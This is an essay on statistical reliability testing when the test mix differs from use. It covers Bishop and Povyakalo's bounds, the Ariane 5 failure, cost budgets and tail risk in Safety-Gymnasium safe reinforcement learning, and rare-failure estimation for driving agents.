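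The differences come from code that rarely runs. Much of TRIPV's logic checks for readings at the edges of the sensor ranges, and readings from the middle of the range seldom trigger these checks. Of the 140 segments that could run, six never ran in 10,000 cycles of normal inputs. Those cycles could not have revealed a fault in these six segments, and a profile with more extreme readings may run them constantly. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, present the same mechanism as an advantage because tests that follow the operational profile tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, but this advantage lasts only until the profile changes.

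The factors in the table rescale a bound, so they don't mean that TRIPV failed 346 times as often. Bishop also knew of 12 real faults in the program and measured how often each caused a failure under each profile, with only one fault active at a time. From these rates he calculated how reliable the program would be after a given number of tests, assuming that testers removed each fault at its first failure. Switching from normal to uniform inputs greatly increased the failure probability, and switching from uniform to normal inputs reduced it. In both cases the result stayed below the rescaled bound. The bounds also held when he repeated the exercise with PREPRO, a European Space Agency program for antenna calculations with 28 known faults. The factors for PREPRO were much smaller, 1.1 in one direction and 3.8 in the other, so a mismatch between profiles doesn't always change the bound dramatically.

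Two programs are a small sample, and the theory depends on four assumptions: each fault sits in a single segment, failures occur in proportion to how often the faulty segment runs, every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and the segments' execution rates describe the profile completely. Bishop defends the first by noting that a fault spread over many segments should have a factor close to the average. On the third, he concedes that complex code can contain more faults per line, but this matters only if the faults are concentrated in the segments whose use increases most.

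The weakest assumption is that failures are proportional to execution. When a segment runs several times per cycle, this assumption is conservative, because repeated failures within a cycle count as one. But a segment can also run as often as before on different values and fail on the new ones. The scale factor would then be 1 even though the failure probability had risen. Bishop excludes this case by assuming that execution rates fully describe the profile, which is a strong assumption for a program that does arithmetic on sensor readings.

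### A bound for any mix of demands

Bishop and Povyakalo's later method divides the demands into classes, and needs neither an estimate of the number of faults nor measurements inside the program. Let class $i$ have $n_i$ of the $N$ tests, a share $p_i$ of the demands in use and an unknown pfd of $q_i$. The pfd in use is $\sum_i p_iq_i$, as before, and the probability that all $N$ tests pass is $\prod_i(1-q_i)^{n_i}$. The method finds the largest pfd in use among all combinations of $q_i$ for which this probability is at least $\alpha$.

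There is no simple exact solution for every profile. Bishop and Povyakalo replace each $1-q_i$ by $e^{-q_i}$, which is never smaller. This admits a few more combinations, so the answer can only be too cautious. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

$$\sum_i n_iq_i\le\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

One can read this as a fixed allowance of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Raising $q_i$ by one unit uses up $n_i$ of the allowance and adds $p_i$ to the pfd in use. The worst case therefore spends the whole allowance on the class with the highest ratio of $p_i$ to $n_i$, the one with the fewest tests for its share of use. This gives

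$$\text{pfd}\le\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The formula can be far too pessimistic if the worst class has fewer than $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests, because that class's $q_i$ would have to exceed 1. Three tests are enough to avoid this at 95% confidence, and five at 99%.

If the test had the right mix, every ratio is $1/N$ and the formula reduces to $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. Write $\hat p_i=n_i/N$ for the share of class $i$ in the test. A mismatch then multiplies the bound by

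$$S=\max_i\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}.$$

These are the same ratios as the weights in ordinary reweighting, but the bound uses the largest one instead of averaging over the results. Both sets of shares add up to one, so if the two mixes differ, at least one class must be more common in use than in the test. Any mismatch therefore raises the bound. For 5,000 clean tests, the claim of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence holds as long as no class is more than 1.67 times as common in use as in the test. If a class had 50 of the 5,000 tests but made up 2% of demands instead of 1%, the bound would rise to 0.0012.

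Bishop and Povyakalo work through a plan with 3,000 tests in five classes. In the table, the share of class 3 is 0.1 higher than expected and the share of class 5 is 0.1 lower. The last column shows $p_i/n_i$ multiplied by $\ln 20$, and its largest value is the bound.

| Class | Tests | Share in test | Share in use | Bound if this class is the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.0010 |
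| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.0010 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 0.0509 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.0010 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.0008 |

With the expected mix, the bound is 0.0010. After the shift, $S$ is 0.102/0.002, or 51, and the bound is 0.051. The exact numerical solution is lower, at 0.040, because the approximation is poor for a class with only six tests, but it is still 40 times the original bound. Six clean tests in class 3 are compatible with a failure probability as high as 39%, since software that bad would still pass all six 5% of the time. That hardly mattered when class 3 made up 0.2% of demands, but at 10.2% the class contributes 0.102 × 0.39, or 0.040, to the bound.

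Counting the tests that fit the new mix also shows the loss. If class 3 makes up 10.2% of demands, a representative sample with six class 3 tests has only about 59 tests in total, which is 3,000 divided by 51. The other 2,941 are surplus tests from the other classes. Earlier researchers had suggested discarding tests that don't fit a new profile, and the derivation gives a formal reason to do so.

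Ehrenberger's formula averages $p_i/n_i$, weighted by the shares in use, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo take the maximum. For the shifted mix it gives about 0.006, well below the exact bound of 0.040. (Bishop and Povyakalo quote 0.00207, which seems to leave out the factor $\ln 20$.) Averaging is right when the failure rates have been measured, but here they are unknown, and a test without failures doesn't rule out that all the risk is in the class with six tests.

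### Extra tests for uncertain shares

The remedy is to test a class more often than its expected share requires. If a class's share could exceed its expected value by $\Delta p$, Bishop and Povyakalo add $N\Delta p$ tests to it, which they call padding. In the example, an uncertainty of 0.1 means 300 extra tests.

| Test plan | Total tests | Highest bound if any one share may be 0.1 too low |
|---|---|---|
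| Original | 3,000 | 0.051 (exact: 0.040) |
| 300 more in class 3 | 3,300 | 0.0023 |
| 300 more in every class | 4,500 | 0.0010 |

With 306 tests in class 3, a rise in its share to 10.2% leaves the bound at 0.0010. The worst remaining case is a rise in class 1's share from 7.8% to 17.8%, which gives a bound of 0.0023. (The published table has 0.0022, apparently a misprint, as the text mentions an increase by a factor of 2.3.) So a tenth more tests than originally planned removes most of the exposure. Removing the rest takes 50% more tests than the original plan, because the classes that were already well tested also need more.

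Padding adds the fewest tests when the uncertainty in a class's share is small in absolute terms, even if it is large relative to the share. Bishop and Povyakalo give the example of 50 very rare classes, each topped up to at least five tests. This adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a bound of 10⁻³ at 99% confidence. The protection is modest because five tests in 4,600 cover a class only up to a share of about 0.1%.

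They also warn that a class of demands expected to make up one in a million could actually make up one in ten thousand, which would loosen the bound by a factor of 100. This is a serious problem for a claim of around 10⁻⁶ but not for a claim of 10⁻³, because a class that makes up one demand in ten thousand can add at most 10⁻⁴ to the pfd, even if the system fails on it every time.

If engineers know only that no class has a share above $p_{\max}$, every class needs $(p_{\max}/q_t)\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests to reach a target of $q_t$. If they know nothing about the shares, $p_{\max}$ is 1, and a target of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests in each class, or 15,000 for five classes. If they knew the profile exactly, they would need only 3,000 in total. With 50 classes, knowing the profile would reduce the number of tests by 147,000.

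A team with only 3,000 tests can still choose how to divide them among the classes. Dividing them in proportion to expected use gives a bound of 0.0010 if the expected mix is right, but 0.39 if all the demands turn out to be in class 3. An equal split, with 600 tests in each class, gives 0.0025 for the expected mix and at most 0.005 for any mix. This split is reasonable if the plant's engineers are guessing at the mix, but a poor choice if they have good records.

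Reactor engineers can't count accidents in a log as a telephone company counts calls, so they have to estimate the share of each scenario from a model of the plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes a project in which Brookhaven National Laboratory took the demand scenarios for a test reactor from the reactor's existing risk assessment and simulated them to produce realistic inputs. A risk assessment estimates how often rare incidents will occur, and those estimates are bound to be rough for incidents that have never happened at the plant.

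Bishop's earlier paper considers the same choice at the level of code. Bishop calls a test "fair" if it runs each branch in proportion to the amount of code that only that branch can reach. The bound is then the same under every operational profile, as it was for the three-segment program with an equal split. This is hard to achieve in real programs, where a loop may run more times in use than in the test, several parts of a program may call the same subroutine, and decisions may depend on each other. For example, no set of tests can make a value exceed 10 in half the tests and exceed 20 in 90% of them.

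Testers can still get closer to a fair test by changing the distribution of inputs. Bishop calculated the highest possible scale factor for TRIPV under any operational profile. It was 1,059 when the test inputs followed a normal distribution, 10 for an inverse normal one, 6.6 for a uniform one, and 5.0 for one that leaned only slightly towards the ends of the range. He nevertheless advises against giving up realistic tests, because no one has tried the theory on realistic programs. He would add tests for the segments that run least, count the tests that programmers have already run on separate modules, and, after the system enters service, monitor which code runs.

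Uniform inputs did well on TRIPV only because its range checks cover a fair part of the input range. If one reading in a million triggers a check, 10,000 uniform tests will most likely miss it. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a message on a system safety mailing list, quotes another clause from the statistical annex of IEC 61508 that requires only a uniform distribution over the input space. The writer wonders whether the purpose was to save money. That clause can't be a general substitute for knowing the profile, because it bounds the pfd only for uniform inputs.

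A test can be both realistic and robust. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports ways to define statistical tests that meet both a reliability target and the traditional criteria for adequate testing. For a reactor, the sensible plan is probably a realistic test large enough to support the claim, with extra tests for every class of demand whose share could plausibly become large enough to matter. This works only for classes the engineers have thought of, and, like reweighting, it assumes that the tests within a class resemble the demands within it.

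### Ariane 5 and the class with no tests

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket took off from Kourou in French Guiana. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the cause was an error in software that the rocket shared with its predecessor, Ariane 4. The error had never led to such a failure on Ariane 4.

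The software belonged to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One part aligned the system before launch and had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight, so that a crew could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

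Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A variable related to this velocity became too large for the 16-bit integer the program converted it to, which can hold no value above 32,767. The error shut down the computer of the inertial reference system. The backup ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier, so the redundancy did not help, as expected in a common mode failure. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

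The programmers had found seven variables that could cause an error of this kind and had added protection for four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, believing that these variables either had physical limits or had a large margin of safety. This was true of the velocity variable on an Ariane 4 trajectory.

Nobody tested the system on an Ariane 5 trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory data out of its specification, and the simulations of complete flights used a software model instead of the real unit. The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), states that the tests were "not sufficiently representative".

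Ariane 4 had supplied many clean runs with one class of trajectory and none with the other, but in use every run was in the untested class. The overlap condition therefore fails completely, because reweighting would give the Ariane 4 runs a weight of zero and there are no results from the other class to use instead.

Bishop and Povyakalo's reasoning at least gives a valid answer. If a class has no tests, raising its pfd uses up none of the allowance, so the worst case sets that pfd to 1. With $p_0$ for the total share of the untested classes, the bound becomes

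$$\text{pfd}\le p_0+\max_{n_i>0}\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

For Ariane 5, $p_0$ was 1, so the flights of Ariane 4 didn't rule out any failure probability. For a reactor where untested kinds of incident make up 0.2% of demands, the bound can't go below 0.002 however many tests the engineers run on the other kinds, so the tests can't support a claim of 10⁻³.

A measure based on code execution would not have revealed the problem. The alignment software ran during the first 40 seconds of flight on both rockets, so its execution rate was about the same, and Bishop's scale factor for that part of the program would have been close to 1. Only the numbers it processed were different, and his theory has to exclude that case by assumption. He treats code that never ran in the test as if it had run $1/(eT)$ times per cycle, and he did this for six segments of TRIPV. But that figure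 comes from his assumptions about where faults are, not from test results, and it wouldn't have applied to alignment code that had run on every flight.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, give the first Ariane 5 control system a 100% probability of destroying the rocket. Their method draws confidence from a period without accidents, and it requires that neither the system nor its use changes. The Ariane engineers changed the use but not the software. They had an operational profile, because they had predicted the trajectory before the launch and nobody needed to estimate how often Ariane 5 would fly it. The Inquiry Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also had the flight simulated afterwards with the real trajectory and software, and the simulation reproduced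 the failure. Because the software was certain to fail on that trajectory, one such simulation before the launch would have revealed the problem.

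## The budget of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium

The usual cost budget on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark is 25 per episode. A program generates every episode, and its settings determine how often each kind of situation comes up, so researchers don't have to estimate those frequencies. A policy that meets the budget has met it only for the mix of layouts the program generates.

### Robots, hazards and random layouts

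*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of simulated tasks that extends an older one called Safety Gym. In one task, PointGoal1, a simple robot called Point turns and drives forwards or backwards on a flat floor to reach a goal. Whenever it arrives, a new goal appears at a random place. The rest of the layout stays the same until the next episode, which starts with a new random layout. Circles on the floor mark hazards, which the robot can drive through but should avoid. *Safe CoR* (2024), which uses the Goal task to test an algorithm, gives the number of hazards as eight. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step inside a hazard adds one to the episode's cost. A budget of 25 therefore allows the robot to be in hazards for 2.5% of its steps on average.

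Other tasks use a car or a four-legged robot, have the robot press buttons or push a box, and add fragile vases, pillars or moving obstacles. The number at the end of a task's name is its level. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many more.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and randomised its layouts so that a robot couldn't succeed by memorising a path. They didn't reserve separate layouts for testing, though their tool lets users do so. A trained robot's test layouts will almost never repeat a training layout, but they come from the same distribution, so reweighting from one set to the other would give every layout a weight of one.

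The designers of a task choose how many objects of each kind it contains, where each kind can appear and where the robot can start. These choices form an implicit operational profile. They determine how often a hazard lies between the robot and its goal, even if nobody writes that frequency down. Suppose each hazard had a 10% chance of lying on the straight line to the first goal, independently of the others. At least one hazard would then obstruct the line in 10% of episodes if the task had one hazard, 57% if it had eight and 81% if it had sixteen.

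Designers can also place the hazards by hand. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) has one scenario in which a single large hazard obstructs the shortest path from start to goal in every episode, and another with several small hazards near the goal. Both use the Point robot and the Goal task, but a cost measured in one would poorly predict the cost in the other.

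The cost can differ several times over between levels. Ji and colleagues trained the car with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores safety cost. Its mean cost per episode was 58.9 on CarGoal1 and 215.7 on CarGoal2, while its return, the total reward in an episode, was similar, at 32.6 and 31.6. The two policies were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layouts. But neither was trained to reduce cost, and both did the task about equally well, which suggests that most of the increase comes from the extra obstacles.

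The same arithmetic applies when researchers average an algorithm's scores over several tasks. Ray and colleagues measured how far each algorithm's mean cost exceeded the budget, as a fraction of PPO's excess. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) scored 0.35 on tasks with the Point robot, 0.36 with the car and 1.07 with the four-legged robot. Its overall score of 0.59 is the average of these three, because each robot has six of the 18 tasks. Someone who builds only wheeled robots should expect about 0.36.

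### Where the 25 comes from

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), presents it as a way to measure progress towards systems that respect safety constraints while they learn. The software has no built-in budget. Ray and colleagues regard the budget as a choice for a system's human designer. In their own experiments they set it to 25 for every robot, task and level, without explaining why.

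Ji and colleagues kept 25 as the cost limit for all their constrained algorithms, and Tetteh and Fleming use it too. Ray and colleagues note that 25 points in 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, and some researchers have kept this rate while changing the episode. *Safe CoR* sets its threshold at 0.025 for the Goal task and 0.02 for the Button task. Tetteh and Fleming mention 2025 work by McCarthy and colleagues that uses 400-step episodes and a budget of 10, which is also 0.025 per step.

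How strict a budget of 25 is depends on how an episode is defined. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy* (2022) describes a version of Safety Gym in which an episode ends when the robot reaches its first goal, or after 1,000 steps if it never does. A robot that reaches the goal after 200 steps could spend an eighth of them in hazards and still have a cost of only 25. In the standard version, it would have to pursue further goals for another 800 steps under the same budget.

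A common limit is useful for comparing algorithms, and 25 works as well as another number would. Nobody derived it from an amount of harm, whereas the objective of 200 failures per million calls in Musa's telephone example came from what users would tolerate. The layouts also don't represent any building in which a robot will work. Meeting the limit shows that an algorithm can trade reward for safety, but not that the resulting robot is safe enough for a particular use.

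The count also doesn't reflect how the cost builds up within an episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that expected cost doesn't distinguish infrequent severe events from frequent mild ones. A robot that drives straight through a hazard for 25 steps has the same cost as one that touches the edges of hazards 25 times for one step each. They propose measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, which would be 25 for the first robot and 1 for the second. This measure is still an average over episodes, so it also depends on the mix.

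### The worst tenth of episodes

Tetteh and Fleming examined how cost is distributed across episodes. They trained policies with five standard algorithms, ran each policy for 100 episodes, and compared its mean cost with the mean of its ten costliest episodes. This second figure is an estimate of the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If $C_{(1)}\le\dots\le C_{(100)}$ are the costs in ascending order, the estimate is

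$$\widehat{\text{CVaR}}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)} .$$

They call a policy tail-safe if this figure is within the budget of 25. The evaluation uses the same sequence of random seeds for every policy, which is a fair way to compare them on the same task. The table shows averages over the available training runs, usually three.

| Task | Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Mean of worst tenth |
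|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |

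Only CPO meets the budget on average, but its return of 2.9 means it hardly does the task. Its worst ten of 100 episodes have an average cost of 139, more than five times the budget. These ten contribute 13.9 points to the mean cost of 19. The other 90 contribute 5.1 points and average 5.7 per episode.

A small change in the mix would raise the mean to 25. This would happen if episodes like those in the worst tenth made up 14.5% of the total instead of 10%, and the rest still averaged 5.7. Since the policies act without randomness, the high-cost episodes must differ from the low-cost ones in their layouts or in where the goals appear. CPO could therefore exceed the budget in a building with more of the high-cost layouts.

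PointPush1, in which the robot pushes a box, is an even more extreme case. OQ-SAC, an algorithm that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, has a mean cost of 20 there and an average of 204 in the worst tenth of episodes, a ratio they give as 10.2. If costs can't be negative, the ratio can't exceed 10, because the worst tenth alone contributes a tenth of its average to the mean. The extra 0.2 comes from rounding, and practically all of the cost falls in the worst tenth. If the share of these episodes rose from 10% to 12.3%, the mean cost would reach the budget of 25.

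Such policies are hard to assess with small tests. Ten random episodes have a 35% chance of including none from the worst tenth, and CPO's mean cost would then appear to be about 6. With 100 episodes, missing the worst tenth entirely is very unlikely, but the estimate of the tail still uses only about ten episodes.

These figures describe particular policies and may be less typical of the algorithms. Ji and colleagues report a return of 20.5 and a mean cost of 27.4 for CPO on PointGoal1, so their robot was far more capable and slightly less safe. The three implementations of CPO they compared on this task had mean costs from 1.10 to 2.05 times the budget. Training time may also matter. Ray and colleagues trained their Point robots for ten million steps and found that the Lagrangian algorithms, which raise or lower a penalty on cost until the mean meets the budget, enforced the budget fairly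 reliably. Tetteh and Fleming trained for one million steps, and their TRPO-Lagrangian policies had a mean cost of nearly twice the budget. Longer training might lower both the means and the tails, so the table is better evidence that a mean can hide a bad tail than of how bad the tail has to be.

Training against the tail directly didn't solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of stricter constraint on PointGoal1. One adds the unused part of the budget to what the robot observes, and another estimates the worst outcomes of each action and penalises them. As the penalties became stronger, the return fell towards zero, but the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. In the speed-limited locomotion tasks, several methods produced policies with good returns and safe tails. These tasks have no obstacle layouts, so their episodes are more uniform, which may explain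 the difference. But the two kinds of task differ in many other ways, and Tetteh and Fleming say that they can't separate the causes.

### Tail costs under another mix

The worst tenth also depends on the mix. The table also shows the worst tenth for the earlier policy, which has a cost of 100 in one kind of episode and zero in the others, as the share of episodes with cost 100 varies.

| Share of costly episodes | Mean cost | Mean of worst tenth |
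|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 20 |
| 5% | 5 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 30% | 30 | 100 |

The policy is tail-safe when costly episodes make up 2% of the mix, but not when they make up 5%. Below 10%, the tail figure rises in proportion to the share of costly episodes, as the mean does. Above 10%, the tail figure stays constant because the worst tenth of episodes are all costly, while the mean keeps rising and exceeds the budget at 25%. Reporting a tail figure without the episode distribution therefore omits the same information as reporting a mean without it.

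A tail figure nevertheless gives some protection against changes in the mix, and one can say exactly how much. Suppose someone reweights the 100 test episodes but lets none count more than ten times as much as before. The highest mean they can reach comes from giving the ten costliest episodes a weight of ten and all the others a weight of zero, and this mean is the average of the worst tenth. In general,

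$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\max_w\;\mathbb{E}[w\,C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le w\le\frac{1}{\alpha},\;\;\mathbb{E}[w]=1 .$$

A tail-safe policy therefore meets the budget on average in every mix where no kind of episode is more than ten times as common as in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound also depends on the largest ratio between how common a kind of episode is in the new mix and in the test. For the CPO policies, the mean cost could be as high as 139 in a mix within the same tenfold limit.

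As with reweighting, this requires a fixed policy and overlap between the episodes seen in testing and in use. The hundred episodes also have to be enough to estimate the tail. If these conditions hold, a tail requirement is a sensible choice for a developer who expects the mix to change but doesn't know how.

### More hazards on the same floor

Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. They trained a new OQ-SAC policy for each number, with the same settings and a single random seed, and ran each policy for 100 episodes.

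| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Mean of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

The robot did the task about equally well with one, four and eight hazards, but the cost of its worst episodes rose steeply as the number of hazards increased. Their table doesn't include mean costs, but a minimum can be calculated from the other columns. With eight hazards, 66 episodes were over budget. The ten worst cost 1,769 in total and the other 56 each cost more than 25, so the mean was above 31. With sixteen hazards, the same calculation gives a mean above 46, although 63% of the episodes were within budget.

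The policy for two hazards does not fit the pattern. It earned no reward, stayed within budget in 94% of episodes and had a worse tail than the policy for four hazards. Its training run may have gone wrong, but it is impossible to tell with only one seed per row. Tetteh and Fleming therefore treat the comparison as a sensitivity check, which can't establish a systematic effect.

Even with more seeds, the table would combine two effects, because each row has different layouts and a different policy trained on those layouts. The table doesn't show the safety cost of the policy trained with eight hazards on a floor with sixteen, which the buyer of a finished robot would need to know.

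### How the mix determines the policy

An example with two classes of episode separates these effects. In each episode, a robot can take a fast or a slow option. The fast option has a safety cost of 10 and a reward of 10 in class A, and a safety cost of 100 and a reward of 150 in class B. The slow option has zero safety cost and zero reward in both classes. The budget is an average safety cost of 10 per episode.

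Let $p$ be the share of class B, and let $a$ and $b$ be the fractions of episodes in each class in which the robot is fast. The best policy solves

$$\max_{0\le a,b\le1}\;10(1-p)\,a+150\,p\,b\quad\text{subject to}\quad 10(1-p)\,a+100\,p\,b\le10 .$$

The robot gains 1.5 points of reward per point of cost in class B but only 1 in class A, so it should use its budget on B first. If B makes up 10% of episodes, being fast in every B episode adds 0.1 × 100 = 10 to the average cost, which uses the whole budget. The best policy is therefore to be fast in B and slow in A, which earns 15.

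If B then rises to 30% and nobody retrains the robot, its expected cost is 30, three times the budget. Retraining on the new mix produces a policy that is fast in only a third of B episodes. Its expected cost is 10, and it earns 15 again.

A smaller share of B changes what the robot does in class A, even though class A itself is unchanged. If B makes up 5% of episodes, being fast in all of them adds 5 to the cost, which leaves 5 for A. The best policy is then fast in 53% of A episodes.

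This can't happen in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the best action in a situation doesn't depend on how common other situations are. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, define an optimal policy for a problem without constraints as one that achieves the highest value from every starting state. With a constraint, they average both the reward and the cost over the distribution of starting states. All the starting states then share one budget, so any cost the robot incurs from one leaves less of the budget for the others.

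Zhu and colleagues also note that an optimal policy in a constrained problem needs to choose at random in at most one state. They trace this to Altman's linear programme, whose variables are how often the policy takes each action in each state. In the example, the robot likewise randomises in only one class, which is B with B at 30% and A with B at 5%. A tester who replaces a random choice with its average or most likely action may measure the cost of a different policy. If a robot that is fast in a third of B episodes always took its most likely action, it would be slow in all of them, and its measured cost would be zero instead of 10.

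A Lagrangian algorithm reaches such a policy by giving cost a weight, $\lambda$. The fast option is then worth taking when its reward exceeds $\lambda$ times its cost. When class B makes up 5% of episodes, the right $\lambda$ is 1, which makes the robot indifferent in class A. When class B makes up 30%, it is 1.5, which makes the robot indifferent in class B. The algorithm finds $\lambda$ from the mix it trains on, and the finished policy keeps acting on that value wherever it is used.

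Ji and colleagues' results for the algorithm FOCOPS show something similar in a real benchmark. Its mean cost was 23.2 on CarGoal1 and 23.0 on CarGoal2, so it met the budget of 25 on both, but its return was 17.6 on the first and only 3.3 on the second. PPO, which ignores the cost, had a return of about 32 on both, so the task hadn't become much harder. With more obstacles around, FOCOPS made much less progress towards the goal within the same budget. Two levels and a few training runs aren't strong evidence, but the difference is in the direction the example predicts.

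Reweighting therefore gives the expected cost of the existing policy under a new mix, which is 30 in the example. It can't predict the cost after retraining, because retraining lowers class B's mean cost per episode from 100 to 33. An existing policy can also be too cautious for a new mix. One trained with B at 30% and used where B makes up 10% has an expected cost of only 3.3 and earns 5, a third of what the budget would allow.

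### A budget that holds for several mixes

Robust constrained reinforcement learning looks for one policy that meets the budget under every distribution in a set. If $U$ is the set of distributions that the developer considers possible, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\rho\in U}J_R(\pi,\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi,\rho)\le d\;\text{ for every }\rho\in U .$$

The policy maximizes reward under the distribution that is worst for reward, and its cost must stay within budget under the distribution that is worst for cost. These can be different distributions.

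Suppose the developer of the two-option robot knows only that B will make up between 10% and 30% of episodes. For a fixed policy, the expected cost is linear in B's share, so the developer only needs to check both ends of the range. The best robust policy is fast in every A episode and in a tenth of B episodes.

| Policy | Cost, B at 10% | Reward, B at 10% | Cost, B at 30% | Reward, B at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
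| Best for B at 10% | 10 | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Best for B at 30% | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Robust for 10% to 30% | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | 11.5 |

The robust policy has a mean cost of 10 in each class, so its expected cost is 10 under any mix of the two, but it earns less reward. Where B makes up 10% of episodes, it earns 10.5 instead of 15, which is 30% less. Where B makes up 30%, it earns 11.5, which is 23% less than the 15 that a policy trained for that mix could earn within the budget.

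Training on the most dangerous mix would also have kept the robot within budget over the whole range (second row), but that policy gets a reward of only 5 when B is rare. The robust policy gets twice as much because it uses its budget on class A, where each point of cost yields less reward but a change in the share of B does no harm.

The loss depends on how much uncertainty the developer allows for. If B could make up between 10% and 12% of episodes, the best robust policy is fast in 83% of B episodes and never in A. Its reward is 12.5 when B makes up 10% of episodes, a loss of 17%. If B's share could exceed one in seven, the robust policy switches to being fast in A. Counting episodes in use before training is therefore worthwhile, because a narrower range increases the reward the robot can earn. A developer who can't count them has to accept the lower reward or risk going over the budget.

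The set can also include different ways the environment responds, such as a more slippery floor. This is harder because small differences multiply over an episode. If each of 1,000 responses is 1% more likely than in the simulator, the whole sequence is about 21,000 times as likely. A tail requirement that covers a tenfold change in the frequency of episodes doesn't cover this, so the developer has to limit the possible responses at each step and train against the worst of them. If the limits are too loose, the worst case can be so dangerous that only a robot that stands still meets the budget.

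Tools for checking a finished policy under changed conditions already exist. Ray and colleagues suggest moving a robot from level 1 to level 2 of the same task, mainly to study how quickly it adapts to new safety requirements. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) provide a set of control tasks, *safe-control-gym*, in which a tester can disturb the robot's control inputs, its measurements and physical properties such as its mass. Tetteh and Fleming could similarly extend their hazard comparison by running each of the five policies on all five numbers of hazards without retraining. That would take 2,500 episodes across 25 combinations and give each policy's cost for each class of layout. Someone who knew how cluttered their own floors were could then reweight those costs and choose among the five policies.

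## Rare failures of driving agents estimated from skewed test episodes

Most of the Safety-Gymnasium policies drive into hazards so often that a hundred episodes give a usable estimate of their mean cost. A competent driving agent, the software that controls a real or simulated car, may not crash once in a hundred thousand episodes. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the testing needed by testing dangerous episodes more often than they occur in use and weighting the results to correct for this. The accuracy of the estimate then depends directly on how well testers know the mix of episodes in use.

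### Ten million ordinary episodes

Suppose that episodes drawn from the mix in use fail with probability $r$, and that a tester estimates $r$ as the share of $n$ such episodes that failed. The standard error of this estimate, as a fraction of $r$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{nr}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{nr}} .$$

The product $nr$ is the expected number of failures, so a relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, that means about ten million episodes. If each episode lasts ten seconds, running them one after another takes more than three years.

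A RAND Corporation study applied similar reasoning to road miles. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. RAND calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. As with clean reactor tests, the required number is 3.0 divided by the target rate. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) compare RAND's approach with their own method in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

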